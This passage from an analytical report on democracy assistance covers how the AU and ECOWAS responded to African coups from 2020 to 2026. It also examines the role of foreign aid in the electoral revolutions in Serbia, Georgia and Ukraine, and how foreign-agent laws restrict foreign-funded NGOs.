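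Burkina Faso's failed coup of September 2015 shows how hard it is to separate these causes even within one case. The former president's elite guard seized the interim president weeks before an election. *Silent Guns* (Schiel and Powell 2017) reports that the AU imposed travel bans and asset seizures on the plotters the next day and suspended the country, while ECOWAS drew up terms of surrender. Crowds protested immediately. The regular army then threatened to retake the capital, and the guard gave up. Schiel and Powell think the army was responding to both the protests and the foreign condemnation. Without the protests, the army might have had to choose between two armed factions with only the foreign condemnation to guide it.

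When they wrote, Africa had gone two years without an attempted coup, and they thought the decline in coups was gaining momentum. The decline did not last, even though the rules stayed in place.

### Coups since 2020

Dersso and Shewadeg count eleven coups in nine African states between 2020 and December 2025, or about 1.8 a year, slightly above the rate before 1990. The total includes Chad, where the army installed the late president's son. Without Chad the total is ten, the same as in The Standard's *Africa coups* (2025). No further coup appears to have succeeded by early December 2026.

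*Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a policy paper by the UN Development Programme, lists six countries that were still suspended from the AU in April 2026.

| Country | Coups | AU suspension, April 2026 | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | In force | No presidential election |
| Chad | April 2021 | Never imposed | Mahamat Déby won the 2024 election |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Lifted January 2026 | Coup leader won the December 2025 election |
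| Sudan | October 2021 | In force | Civil war from 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | In force | No presidential election |
| Niger | July 2023 | In force | Military rule extended to at least 2030 |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Lifted April 2025 | Coup leader won the April 2025 election |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | In force | Elections planned by the end of 2027 |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | In force | Elections moved from December 2026 to November 2028 |

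Three of the nine countries have held a presidential election since their coup, and the man the coup brought to power won each time.

Chad was the first exception. President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, and a military council suspended the constitution and put his son Mahamat in charge. This met the AU's definition of an unconstitutional change, but the Peace and Security Council gave Chad what Dersso and Shewadeg call "exceptional treatment" because Chad was a partner against jihadist groups. The Peace and Security Council decided that members of the military council could not run for office, but the AU didn't enforce this when Mahamat Déby ran in 2024.

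The AU only partly enforced its rules in Gabon. It suspended the country after General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo, but then let Nguema stand in the April 2025 election. He won with about 90% of the vote, and the AU lifted the suspension.

Guinea's readmission took longer. A referendum in September 2025 approved a constitution that allowed members of the junta to run, and Mamady Doumbouya, who had led the coup, won the presidency in December. On 22 January 2026, five days after his inauguration, the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and readmitted the country (Saeed and Weldemariam, *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*).

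Regional bodies responded differently to Madagascar's coup. After weeks of protests over water and power cuts, an elite army unit joined the protesters and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and handed power to the unit's leader, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina. The AU suspended Madagascar on 15 October, a day after the army took control, but SADC, the southern African bloc, did not. Madagascar chaired SADC until 1 November, when the new authorities gave up the position, according to *SADC : Madagascar face au défi de la clarification politique* (Mandimbisoa R., 2026).

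Madagascar's new government promised a two-year transition. A year later, no binding law set that deadline, and organizers were still training facilitators for the national consultation that was supposed to come first. Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar* (2026) reports that Randrianirina had also ruled out a political dialogue.

In Guinea-Bissau, senior officers detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló on 26 November 2025, the day before officials were due to announce the result of an election that both sides expected to win. Dersso and Shewadeg believe Embaló orchestrated the coup to avoid defeat. If so, an incumbent's refusal to leave office was classed as a coup. The AU suspended the country at once. Days before the election set for 6 December 2026, the junta postponed it by nearly two years, and the AU Commission's chairperson asked the junta to reconsider, according to Agence Afrique's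 *L’UA exhorte les autorités de transition bissau-guinéennes à reconsidérer le report* (2026).

Suspension has drawbacks for the AU too. The AU suspended Sudan in October 2021, and the Council renewed the suspension in February 2026, according to JURIST's *African Union condemns ongoing violence and maintains Sudan membership suspension* (2026). Saeed and Weldemariam argue that the suspension made the AU less able to deal with people who would have to agree to any settlement of Sudan's war. Since 2023, the AU has worked around this problem by meeting informally with suspended governments. These meetings keep communication open, but they also make suspension easier for those governments to tolerate.

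### When neighbours threaten force

ECOWAS's clearest success was in forcing out an incumbent, Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia since a coup in 1994. Jammeh lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and conceded, but rejected the result a week later. ECOWAS leaders first sent a delegation that included Ghana's John Mahama, who had just accepted his own election defeat. When talks failed, Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017, and troops from Senegal and other member states entered the Gambia the same day. The head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight, and Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January.

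Almost everything favoured ECOWAS. Senegal surrounds the Gambia on three sides, the Gambian army was tiny, and the elected president was outside Jammeh's reach and could ask for help. Jammeh faced a threat of force, but he also received assurances about his safety and property if he left.

Niger lacked nearly all of these advantages. After General Abdourahamane Tchiani's guards detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to release him or face possible force. It closed borders and froze the state's assets, and Nigeria cut off the electricity it supplied. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an invasion as a war against them too, and Nigeria's Senate opposed sending troops. The deadline passed without an invasion, and ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024 while Bazoum was still detained. He remained in detention in September 2026, according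 to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026).

The threat probably did lasting damage to ECOWAS. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso formed their own alliance in September 2023, announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc, and left a year later. The threat of suspension deters a junta only as much as the junta values membership, and these three, with one another's support and Russian help, valued it less than their freedom to stay in power. ECOWAS must now consider whether a harsh response might drive out another member. But a milder response to Niger might not have worked either, since even heavy sanctions on Mali in 2022 hadn't led to an election. ECOWAS lifted them after Mali's junta promised a 2024 vote, which the junta then postponed.

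Benin's attempted coup of 7 December 2025 went differently because it was still under way when help arrived. Soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence, took over the state broadcaster and announced that they had dissolved the country's institutions. Loyal troops recovered the main sites that morning. Nigeria sent aircraft and ground forces at the government's request. UNDP attributes the coup's failure partly to Benin's stronger institutions. It is unclear whether the loyalists would have won without Nigeria, but Talon was free to ask for help and the plotters didn't yet control the army. In Niger, the plotters already held the president and the capital when ECOWAS issued its ultimatum.

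Foreign troops can also protect a junta. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces for several hours in Niamey, Niger's capital. New Vision reported that Russian paramilitaries helped the government stop the attack. The head of the AU Commission then condemned any attempt to seize power by force, though Niger's government had itself taken power that way and was still suspended.

### Why incumbents rarely face the same penalties

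The presidents who enforce anti-coup rules can all lose their jobs in a coup, and many benefit from loose rules on elections and term limits. In 2015, ECOWAS leaders considered limiting all West African presidents to two terms, but dropped the idea after the Gambia and Togo objected.

The AU's Peace and Security Council has similar conflicts of interest. ISS's *Repositioning the AU PSC* lists Uganda, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon among its current members, whose mandates all end in March 2028. Uganda and Cameroon both abolished presidential term limits in the 2000s, and Côte d'Ivoire's president won a fourth term in 2025. Gabon, led by the general behind its 2023 coup, won its seat less than a year after the AU readmitted it and now helps judge other coups.

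Guinea-Bissau's experience in 2025 allows a comparison of regional responses to disputes under a sitting president and to a coup. In February, ECOWAS sent a mission to settle a dispute over when President Embaló's term ended, but the mission left after the authorities threatened to expel it. The Supreme Court later barred the main opposition leader from running, officially on procedural grounds. ECOWAS kept the country as a full member throughout these events, but the AU suspended it as soon as soldiers removed Embaló.

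Besides self-interest, regional bodies may act less often against incumbents' power grabs because these are harder to identify than coups. The Gambia supports this explanation, since ECOWAS leaders did act against one of their own when the offence was unmistakable. Jammeh had lost an election and admitted it. The offence was less clear in Guinea in 2020, when President Alpha Condé used a referendum to reset the limit on presidential terms. People protested, but neither the AU nor ECOWAS suspended the country. Doumbouya's soldiers overthrew Condé the next year and could present themselves as correcting an abuse.

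Reformers want the AU to treat the two kinds of offence more alike. World Peace Foundation's *Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2016) recommended extending the penalties for coups to systematic violations of human rights and democratic principles. Saeed and Weldemariam want clearer tests for deciding when a country has restored constitutional order and how to treat manipulated amendments. Such tests would help with borderline cases, but several of the governments that have to adopt and apply them might fail them.

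### Has lenient enforcement made coups pay again?

Dersso and Shewadeg argue that the African Union has created a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they expect others to spare them the consequences. An officer who watched Chad and Gabon would conclude that a coup leader who holds an election quickly can keep power and regain recognition.

The timing of the coups makes this argument a poor explanation for the whole wave. Mali's first coup came before Chad's exemption. Nine of the eleven coups had happened by 2024, when Mahamat Déby became the first of these leaders to win an election. If Gabon's readmission was the decisive signal, coups should have become more frequent after it. There were nine in the 64 months from January 2020 to April 2025 (1.7 a year) and two in the following 19 months (1.3 a year). Two coups are far too few to measure a change, but they don't suggest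 an increase.

The AU had also been lenient before, and no wave of coups followed. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz seized power in Mauritania in 2008, won an election the next year, and returned to the AU's meetings. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who removed Egypt's President Morsi in 2013, won the presidency in 2014, and the AU readmitted Egypt within weeks. Africa then had its longest stretch without a coup since decolonization, by ACCORD's account, even though a plotter in 2016 had nearly as much reason to expect leniency as one in 2022.

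The immediate causes of recent coups also had little to do with the AU. The officers in Madagascar joined a protest movement that was already bringing down the government. Benin's plotters complained that the state had neglected soldiers killed in the north. In Niger, some of the 2026 mutineers came from units that had suffered heavy losses against jihadists (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). People with a grievance can still weigh the penalty, but a soldier who faces death at the front, or treason charges if the coup fails, may not care much about Article 25(4).

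Strict enforcement hasn't removed the leaders either. Sudan's generals have spent more than five years under suspension, and in October 2026 they were still asking the AU to take them back, as allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026) reports. They evidently want readmission, but not enough to give up power. Successful coups benefit their leaders, and probably still would if the AU had applied Article 25(4) every time, because that article's main penalty is exclusion from meetings.

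Leniency may have had more influence on what leaders do after a coup, because a junta that expects to be readmitted after winning its own election has less reason to hold one it could lose. In Guinea, the junta's 2021 transitional charter barred its members from running in the next election. In September 2025, five months after the AU accepted Nguema's victory in Gabon, Guinea held a referendum on a constitution that removed this bar. Doumbouya may have planned to run all along, but by then he had little reason to fear that the AU would refuse to recognize the result.

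## Case studies of Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine

In Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, a government tried to steal a national election, crowds protested, and the ruler or his chosen successor lost power. In all three countries, Western donors had funded some of the groups that exposed the fraud. Supporters of democracy assistance often count these "electoral revolutions" among its greatest successes. Critics described the events in Ukraine as an American plot, but McFaul (2004) rejected that accusation in *'Meddling' In Ukraine*.

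### Serbia

After NATO's bombing campaign of 1999, Western governments decided that President Slobodan Milošević had to leave office. They imposed sanctions, isolated him diplomatically and funded his opponents. Thomas Carothers, in a Carnegie Endowment (2001) policy brief, estimates that American public and private groups spent about $40 million on democracy programmes for Serbia between mid-1999 and late 2000. European donors probably spent nearly as much, which would bring the total to almost $8 for each of Serbia's roughly ten million people. At an annual rate, American spending alone was about six times what USAID spent on democracy in an average recipient country.

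The American party institutes trained more than 5,000 opposition activists in campaigning and more than 10,000 in election monitoring. Donors also paid for opinion polls, independent media, a turnout drive and public services in opposition-run towns. Because Milošević kept most foreign aid workers out of the country, donors sent money through couriers and offshore bank accounts, and gave more of it than usual directly to local groups as small grants.

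The vote count is the easiest part of this help to connect to the outcome. On 24 September 2000 a Serbian group called CeSID posted people at 7,000 polling stations to collect the results. The opposition coalition announced its own count that night, knowing that CeSID's figures agreed. CeSID's figures supported the coalition candidate, Vojislav Koštunica, in his claim that he had won more than half the vote and didn't need a runoff. Milošević tried to falsify the result, and on 5 October about a million people converged on Belgrade. Police at the barricades let them through, and Milošević resigned the next day.

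Serbs had started much of this work without foreign help. In 1996, before the opposition parties had received much American aid, they caught Milošević manipulating local elections and forced him to accept their victories after about three months of protest. They had also formed coalitions throughout the 1990s, so American advice deserves only part of the credit for the one in 2000. Serbian activists founded the youth movement Otpor themselves, and the radio station B-92 had been criticizing Milošević since 1989.

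### Georgia

In Georgia, international donors helped pay for the country's first exit polls and first parallel vote count, which Georgian groups ran during the parliamentary election of November 2003 (McFaul 2005, *Transitions from Postcommunism*). Pollsters questioned about 20,000 voters at 500 precincts. The exit polls and the parallel count gave similar results, and both contradicted the official figures. Rustavi-2, the most watched television channel, repeatedly showed these results next to the official ones. Kmara, a youth group modelled on Otpor, then helped organize protests.

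There is much less evidence of outside help in what happened next. On 22 November the opposition leader Mikheil Saakashvili led protesters into parliament and interrupted a speech by President Eduard Shevardnadze. The police barely resisted, and the interior minister later said they hadn't been paid for three months. Shevardnadze resigned the next day, although he hadn't been a candidate in the election.

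Shevardnadze's position had been weak for some time. Saakashvili and other leading allies had abandoned his party, which fell apart in 2001 and 2002. The political scientist Lucan Way (2008) adds in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* that people widely expected Shevardnadze to leave office when his term ended in 2005. The protests may therefore have removed him less than two years early, although he could still have tried to install a successor.

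### Ukraine and the limits of parallel vote counts

The accuracy of a parallel vote count depends largely on how many polling stations are in the sample. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points from one station to another, and that observers record the official tallies at 1,000 randomly chosen stations of equal size. The estimate will usually be accurate to within:

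1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

If the sample gives the president 47% and the official result is 52%, somebody almost certainly changed the figures after the stations finished counting. But if officials put false ballots in the boxes, the station tallies and the parallel count will both include them.

In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma wanted Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych to succeed him, and their side falsified the vote inside polling stations in the runoff of 21 November 2004. The Committee of Voters of Ukraine, a monitoring group, ran a parallel count but didn't publish the results because they revealed no significant fraud.

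Exit polls can catch this kind of fraud because pollsters ask the voters themselves, but many Ukrainians were unwilling to say how they had voted. Two polling firms let people answer anonymously by dropping a paper into a second box. They found that the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, had won by 52% to 44.2%. In the official result, he lost by 49.5% to 46.6%. Other pollsters interviewed voters face to face and got different results, so the government could dispute the finding. The anonymous polls still helped bring people out to protest.

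The dispute was settled by monitors' reports of hundreds of specific violations and by impossibly high official turnout in parts of the east. A few members of the central election commission refused to certify the count, parliament rejected it, and on 3 December the Supreme Court ordered a new runoff. The court could use the monitors' reports as evidence, but not exit polls or parallel counts. Yushchenko won the new vote by 52% to 44%.

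In *Importing Revolution*, McFaul (2006) used more than 100 interviews to trace foreign help through these events and concluded that exposing fraud was the West's main contribution. The National Democratic Institute, an American organization, had suggested creating the Committee of Voters and helped fund it. It also trained Yushchenko's own monitors. Western donors paid for nearly all the anonymous exit poll. Together with Freedom House, the institute brought in 1,000 observers from other formerly communist countries, many of whom spoke Russian and knew the local methods of cheating.

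McFaul found much less foreign influence on the protests. Yushchenko's party had planned them months ahead, apparently without Western aid. It prepared for tens of thousands of people, and around a million came. Kyiv's city government and thousands of small businesses helped keep the protesters warm and fed. Foreign donors helped train Pora, the main youth movement, but Way cites an estimate that donors provided only 2% of its resources. Yushchenko's campaign cost more than $100 million, and most of that came from Ukrainian businesses.

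The effect of diplomacy is harder to assess. On the night Interior Ministry troops prepared to clear the square, Kuchma refused to take a call from Secretary of State Colin Powell. Army commanders had promised to protect the protesters, and Kuchma cancelled the operation. McFaul thinks the size of the crowd deterred violence more than any call from Washington.

Some of the aid failed completely. One American-funded project trained about 100,000 precinct election officials and worked with the central election commission, but most of the commission's members then approved the false result.

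### Three explanations

In *Defining and Domesticating the Electoral Model* (2006), the political scientists Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik credit the opposition's success to a set of methods that activists carried from one country to the next. The main elements were a more united opposition, a sophisticated campaign, drives to register voters and raise turnout, and better checks on the vote count. Slovaks used these methods in 1998 to defeat Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar. Serbs added mass protest because Milošević wouldn't accept defeat. Serbian activists then helped to train Georgians, and activists from both countries helped to train Ukrainians.

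McFaul puts more weight on conditions inside each country. His 2005 article lists seven that all three shared, including an unpopular leader, some independent media and divided security forces. He judged that all of them, except possibly election monitoring, would have been present without Western aid. In *Ukraine Imports Democracy*, McFaul (2007) gives outside help slightly more credit, saying it played a direct causal role in limiting some of Kuchma's power and increasing some of the opposition's. The two positions are compatible if foreign help strengthened a few of many conditions, most of which Ukrainians supplied themselves.

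Way argues that both the methods and the crowds get too much credit. He says a ruler is secure if he has at least one of three things: a well-organized ruling party with roots deeper than patronage, a security force that has won a major conflict, or control over most of the country's wealth. Close ties to the West make it harder to stay in power, because Western governments care more about what happens in those countries and can offer them more. Serbia had lost four wars and owed state employees wages, and Western sanctions and bombing had damaged its economy. Georgia's police were unpaid. In Ukraine, Kuchma relied on rival business groups that deserted him when he looked weak.

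The size of the crowds supports Way's argument, since it predicts the outcomes poorly. The estimates below come from Way and McFaul.

| Protest | Crowd | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serbia, 1996–97 | Hundreds of thousands | Milošević accepted local defeats but kept power |
| Armenia, 1996 | 100,000 to 200,000 | Security forces sealed off the capital and the president stayed |
| Serbia, 2000 | About a million | Milošević resigned |
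| Georgia, 2003 | Tens of thousands | Shevardnadze resigned |
| Ukraine, 2004 | About a million | Yanukovych lost a new vote |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | About 10,000 in the capital | President Askar Akayev gave up power |

Bunce and Wolchik reply that weak rulers can last a long time. In the 2009 exchange *Debating the Color Revolutions*, they accept that some governments are more vulnerable than others but argue that voters turned to the opposition because of its new methods. Milošević and Kuchma had both won earlier elections, so their weaknesses alone don't explain why they lost when they did. *Debating the Color Revolutions* also includes another reply, that a ruler's weakness can't explain why protesters in such different countries acted so similarly, or why attempts spread so quickly.

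Way answers that the rulers had become weaker since those earlier elections. Serbia's two waves of protest can't show which explanation is right, because between 1997 and 2000 the opposition gained better methods and far more foreign money, but Milošević also lost a war and much of his ability to pay the people who protected him.

### Where similar methods failed

Failed attempts are a better test. Before the 2006 presidential election in Belarus, opposition leaders united behind one candidate, Alyaksandr Milinkevich. They had a youth movement with Serbian support, stayed non-violent, chose a colour and put up tents after the fraudulent vote. President Alyaksandr Lukashenka was never in danger of losing power. The state controlled about 80% of the economy and employed many people on short contracts, so they could lose their livelihoods if they joined the opposition. Most of the activists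 Way met were unemployed or made a living from small trade.

Belarus shows that the model isn't enough to defeat a strong ruler. Belarus and Georgia together also cast doubt on the importance of a united opposition, one of the model's main parts. Georgia's opposition won a parliamentary election while running in three separate blocs. Unity probably matters more in a presidential election, where rival candidates split the vote, than in Georgia's election, which awarded seats in proportion to votes. But the Belarusian opposition united for a presidential election and still lost.

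In Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of November 2005, the opposition was more united than before and hoped to repeat what had happened in Georgia and Ukraine. *Azerbaijan's 2005 Parliamentary Elections* attributes the opposition's failure to President Ilham Aliyev's control of the security forces, oil and gas revenue, and broadcasting. Crisis Group's *Azerbaijan's 2005 Elections* (2005) reports that the opposition protested peacefully and filed complaints in court, and also describes popular apathy.

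Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2006* (2006) reports that Aliyev's government detained more than 600 people after the 2003 presidential election, including many election officials who had refused to certify false results. In Ukraine, similar refusals helped send the dispute to parliament and the Supreme Court. Monitors' evidence is much less useful if officials are jailed for acting on it.

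Azerbaijan is an imperfect test of the model, though, because foreign pressure may have been weaker there. The United States had warned that it would respond to any tampering (Nuriev 2005, *Elections in Azerbaijan*), but observers still recorded fraud. Babajew (2006) argues in *A Failed Test of Democracy* that Western governments put stability first. If so, Azerbaijan's opposition had the local elements of the model but lacked the foreign ones.

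These failures support Way's theory, but it has had mixed success in predicting later events. In 2008 he called Armenia and Belarus particularly vulnerable, and said Moldova's Communists were the strongest ruling party in the former Soviet Union. Protesters forced out Armenia's leader in 2018, but Belarus's Lukashenka survived enormous protests in 2020 with Russian support, and Moldova's Communists lost power in 2009.

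### Process tracing and famous successes

The cross-national studies of democracy aid would count the grants to Ukraine's election monitors and the training of its election officials as the same kind of spending. Process tracing follows each separately and shows that the monitors' reports reached the Supreme Court, while the trained officials' superiors approved the false count. It also shows that the parallel count can't have brought anyone into the streets, because nobody published it.

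But it is harder to work out what would have happened without the aid. Way argues that Yushchenko's campaign could have paid for the exit polls itself, which is probably true given its budget. However, the government could easily have dismissed a poll funded by Yushchenko's backers. Foreign money may have mattered mainly because it let a group outside the campaign produce the figures. In Serbia, CeSID's count similarly made the opposition's own count more credible.

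The people involved also have reasons to mislead researchers. Serbian opposition leaders visiting Washington thanked American officials for their support, but at home Zoran Djindjić, who became prime minister, denied that the campaign had received any help beyond some monitoring training. Aid organizations, by contrast, have reason to exaggerate how much they helped. McFaul's interviewees included many people who worked for USAID or for groups it funded, and only a handful who had worked for Kuchma or Yanukovych.

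The bias towards famous successes is a larger problem. Suppose activists use the electoral model in 20 elections, and five incumbents lose, all of whom would have lost anyway. A study of only those five elections would find youth movements and vote monitors in every case, and might credit them with the victories. McFaul himself warned that seven causes are too many to explain three outcomes. With only successes to compare, he couldn't tell which of the seven were necessary.

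Bunce and Wolchik, in *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries*, reduce this problem by comparing six elections in which authoritarian rulers or their parties lost with five in which they survived. They and their colleagues conducted more than 200 interviews. The comparison can show which methods appeared in both groups, but six out of eleven isn't the model's success rate, because they chose the cases partly by their results. Eleven elections are also too few to separate the effects of the methods from those of the governments' own weaknesses.

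### After the rulers fell

Removing a ruler didn't determine what kind of government followed. All three countries improved at first, but Freedom House rated each of them only Partly Free for 2024, and it has never rated Georgia Free.

| Country | Years rated Free since the revolution | Score for 2024, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serbia | 2002–2017 | 56 |
| Georgia | None | 55 |
| Ukraine | 2005–2009 | 51 |

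Azerbaijan and Belarus both scored below 10. A successful revolution might not have raised their scores by 40 points or more, because the strengths that kept their rulers in office also made those countries harder to democratize.

In Serbia, the deal that prevented bloodshed in October 2000 left senior security officials in their posts. McFaul writes that one of the men who negotiated it appears to have ordered Djindjić's murder in 2003. Aleksandar Vučić, who had been Milošević's information minister, came to power with a new party in 2012 and gradually weakened the media and other checks on the government. After a station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad in November 2024 and killed 16 people, students led mass protests against corruption that continued through 2025.

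Saakashvili won Georgia's presidency in January 2004 with 96% of the vote and faced few restraints. His government reduced everyday corruption but used force against protesters in 2007. In 2012 his party lost a parliamentary election and accepted defeat, which gave Georgia its first peaceful transfer of power through a vote. The winner, Georgian Dream, later became more authoritarian. It passed a foreign-agent law in 2024, and after a disputed election that October it suspended talks on joining the EU.

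Ukraine's leaders negotiated a compromise in 2004 that moved some powers from the president to parliament and the prime minister. McFaul hoped this would strengthen checks and balances, but Yushchenko soon quarrelled with his allies. *Drop in U.S. aid hits democracy efforts in Ukraine*, a news article from the day of a later election, reported that American funding had risen for only a year and that courts were still open to bribes and political pressure. Yanukovych won the presidency in 2010, and the Constitutional Court cancelled the 2004 compromise that year. Yanukovych jailed his main rival, Yulia Tymoshenko, in 2011 and fled in 2014 after another uprising, in which about 100 protesters died.

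Ukraine's competitive elections have outlasted the coalition that won in 2004. Sitting presidents lost in 2010 and 2019, and both gave up power. Ukraine postponed elections under the martial law it declared after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so its low score for 2024 partly reflects the war.

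## Laws against foreign-funded civil society

A foreign-agent law labels, restricts or penalizes organizations that receive foreign money. Governments began passing such laws in larger numbers in the mid-2000s, after the uprisings in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. These laws threaten much democracy assistance, because vote monitoring, legal aid and independent reporting often depend on local non-governmental organizations (NGOs) funded by foreign donors.

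### How the laws work

A typical law makes an organization register with the government if it receives foreign money and does anything "political", which can include monitoring elections or defending human rights. According to a report by Pousadela (2025) for CIVICUS, a global alliance of civic groups, the organization usually then has to label everything it publishes, undergo audits and file detailed accounts. If it doesn't comply, it risks fines or closure, and its staff may go to prison. The definitions are often so vague that officials can choose whom to pursue.

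Other laws restrict the money directly by capping the foreign share of an NGO's budget, taxing foreign grants, requiring official approval for each grant, or making the money pass through a state bank. *The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry 2022) found that between 1990 and 2013, 38 countries required approval for foreign funding, 24 had prohibitions on it, and 12 made NGOs receive it through state banks.

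### Russia, Ethiopia and Georgia

Russia's "foreign agent" law took effect in November 2012, after mass protests over Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. It applied to NGOs that received foreign money and engaged in political activity. Many Russians take the term to mean a spy, and by 2016 at least 30 groups had closed rather than accept the label.

Russia extended its "foreign agents" law to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals in 2019 and 2020. Since 2022 the government has only had to show that someone is under "foreign influence", not that they received foreign money. Only 4% of the people and organizations designated in 2025 received foreign funding, according to a deputy justice minister quoted in Meduza's *Russia's Justice Ministry says 96% of new 'foreign agents' receive no foreign funding* (2026).

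Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Paper on the Human Rights Situation in the Russian Federation* (2026) counts 1,227 names on Russia's foreign-agent register in July 2026. Under a separate 2015 law, Russia has also banned 367 organizations as "undesirable", a third of them in the past year. Since October 2025, prosecutors have been able to bring criminal charges under the foreign-agent law after a single earlier misdemeanour. An August 2026 law freezes the bank accounts and property of exiles convicted of such offences.

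From 2009, an Ethiopian law barred any group that received more than 10% of its money from abroad, including from Ethiopians living abroad, from working on human rights, governance or conflict resolution. *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) reports that only 12 or 13 of 125 local human rights and democracy groups managed to re-register. Pousadela gives a much lower figure of at least 17 organizations that had closed or completely changed their work by 2019. Ethiopia replaced the law that year, after a change of government, and removed the 10% cap.

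Georgia has combined several methods. Protests forced the government to withdraw a bill in 2023, but it passed a renamed version in 2024. The law required NGOs and media outlets that got more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power". In April 2025, parliament added a Foreign Agents Registration Act, with prison terms of up to five years, and required donors to get government approval for grants.

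In March 2026, Georgia amended its laws to make receiving or using a foreign grant without consent a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison. The amendments also covered money donors had already paid. ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* explains that recipients had until 4 April to ask permission to spend what was left.

The government has refused to approve a British-funded election-monitoring project, according to a newspaper summary of Human Rights Watch's findings (The Messenger, *Human Rights Watch*, 2026). Authorities also froze the accounts of 12 groups in 2025 as part of a criminal investigation into the previous year's protests. One group said the freeze hurt it more than any of the new laws, because it had secured funding through 2026 and could not use it.

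In 2025 the government set up an agency to fund NGOs from the state budget instead, but plans to close it by the end of 2026. *Exile, Expulsion, and an Uncertain Future* (Gvadzabia, 2026) reports that Western foundations are leaving too, and that many blame the legislation.

### Newer laws elsewhere

El Salvador passed a foreign-agent law in May 2025 that taxes foreign funding at 30%, according to ONE Campaign's *US aid cuts are damaging democracy*. Slovakia and Zimbabwe also went ahead with restrictive laws despite opposition. A 2025 Hungarian bill would have let a government office bar organizations from receiving foreign funding if it judged them a threat to sovereignty, but the ruling party postponed the vote. An Israeli bill would tax foreign donations to NGOs at 80%.

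The largest counts of affected organizations come from older laws. More than 20,000 Indian organizations had lost permission to receive foreign donations by late 2022, and another 15,000 had by mid-2024. Many of them ran schools, hospitals and social projects. Nicaragua has used its 2020 foreign-agent law and other laws to close more than 5,600 organizations, about 80% of those it once had. It closed 1,500 of them on one day in August 2024.

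### When governments adopt them

*Defunding Dissent* (Christensen and Weinstein, 2013) found that governments tend to restrict foreign funding of civil society groups when they feel vulnerable at home, but that fear of foreign retaliation can hold them back. The paper used data from nearly 100 countries and case studies from East Africa and the former Soviet Union.

*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) studied 153 low- and middle-income countries from 1993 to 2012, 39 of which adopted laws restricting foreign-funded civil society. A roughly 2.7-fold increase in a country's foreign aid (one log unit) was associated with a 6.7% higher probability of adopting such a law, or 11% higher after competitive elections. With 39 adoptions in 20 years, the average risk was about 1.3% per country per year. If 6.7% is a relative increase, which fits the paper's description of the effect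 as modest, that much more aid would raise the annual risk only to about 1.4%.

Chaudhry covered nearly all countries from 1990 to 2013, including rich ones, and also found that each step up a seven-point scale of electoral competitiveness raised the odds of a barrier to foreign funding by about 31%. Governments facing protests were more likely to use violence against activists, probably because a law takes too long to pass. Governments were also more likely to restrict NGOs if their neighbours had done so.

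Chaudhry found that countries more dependent on aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding, the opposite of what Dupuy and colleagues found. Their study measured the amount of aid, which is large in a country like India even though it is a small part of the economy. Chaudhry measured aid as a share of GDP, which better reflects how much a government has to lose. In 2016, Kyrgyz legislators who helped defeat a Russian-style bill said the country needed the foreign money, but Kyrgyzstan passed such a law in 2024.

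### Does democracy aid provoke the laws?

Some rulers have said openly that they were responding to foreign-backed uprisings. *Civil Society Under Assault* (Rutzen 2015) quotes Belarus's president promising that there would be no "rose, orange, or banana revolutions" in his country. Belarus soon restricted civic groups. A drafter of Russia's law also cited regime change abroad. Between 2004 and 2010, more than 50 countries considered or enacted restrictions on civil society.

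But both cross-national studies of aid measure aid in general, most of which pays for things like health and roads, so they can't show that grants to election monitors provoke a crackdown. They also lack a natural experiment like the EU presidency.

Several cases suggest that threatened rulers would have restricted civil society even without Western democracy assistance. India passed its first law against foreign donations in 1976, long before Western governments spent much on such assistance. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was facing a domestic campaign against corruption, though officials also feared Cold War interference. Russia has kept adding names to its register of "foreign agents" even though hardly any of the newly listed people and groups receive foreign money.

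The events of 2025 also suggest that American money was not the main reason for these laws. El Salvador introduced its tax and Georgia its strictest rules after the United States had cancelled most of its democracy programmes, which should have made such laws less attractive if the money had been the main provocation. The Global Democracy Coalition argues that governments took advantage of weaker American pressure, which would fit Christensen and Weinstein's finding about retaliation. However, European donors were still active in Georgia, and Georgia passed its first law before the cuts.

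The most plausible explanation is that rulers start most crackdowns because their power is threatened, while foreign funding affects the form the crackdowns take. When a government's critics depend on foreign grants, it can weaken them by cutting off the money and call them disloyal.

### Sovereignty and the American comparison

Governments defend these laws as protection against foreign interference. Putin called outside intervention in Russia's politics something "no self-respecting country can accept." In September 2026, Georgian Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze called NGOs an artificial invention for foreign political intervention, according to The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026).

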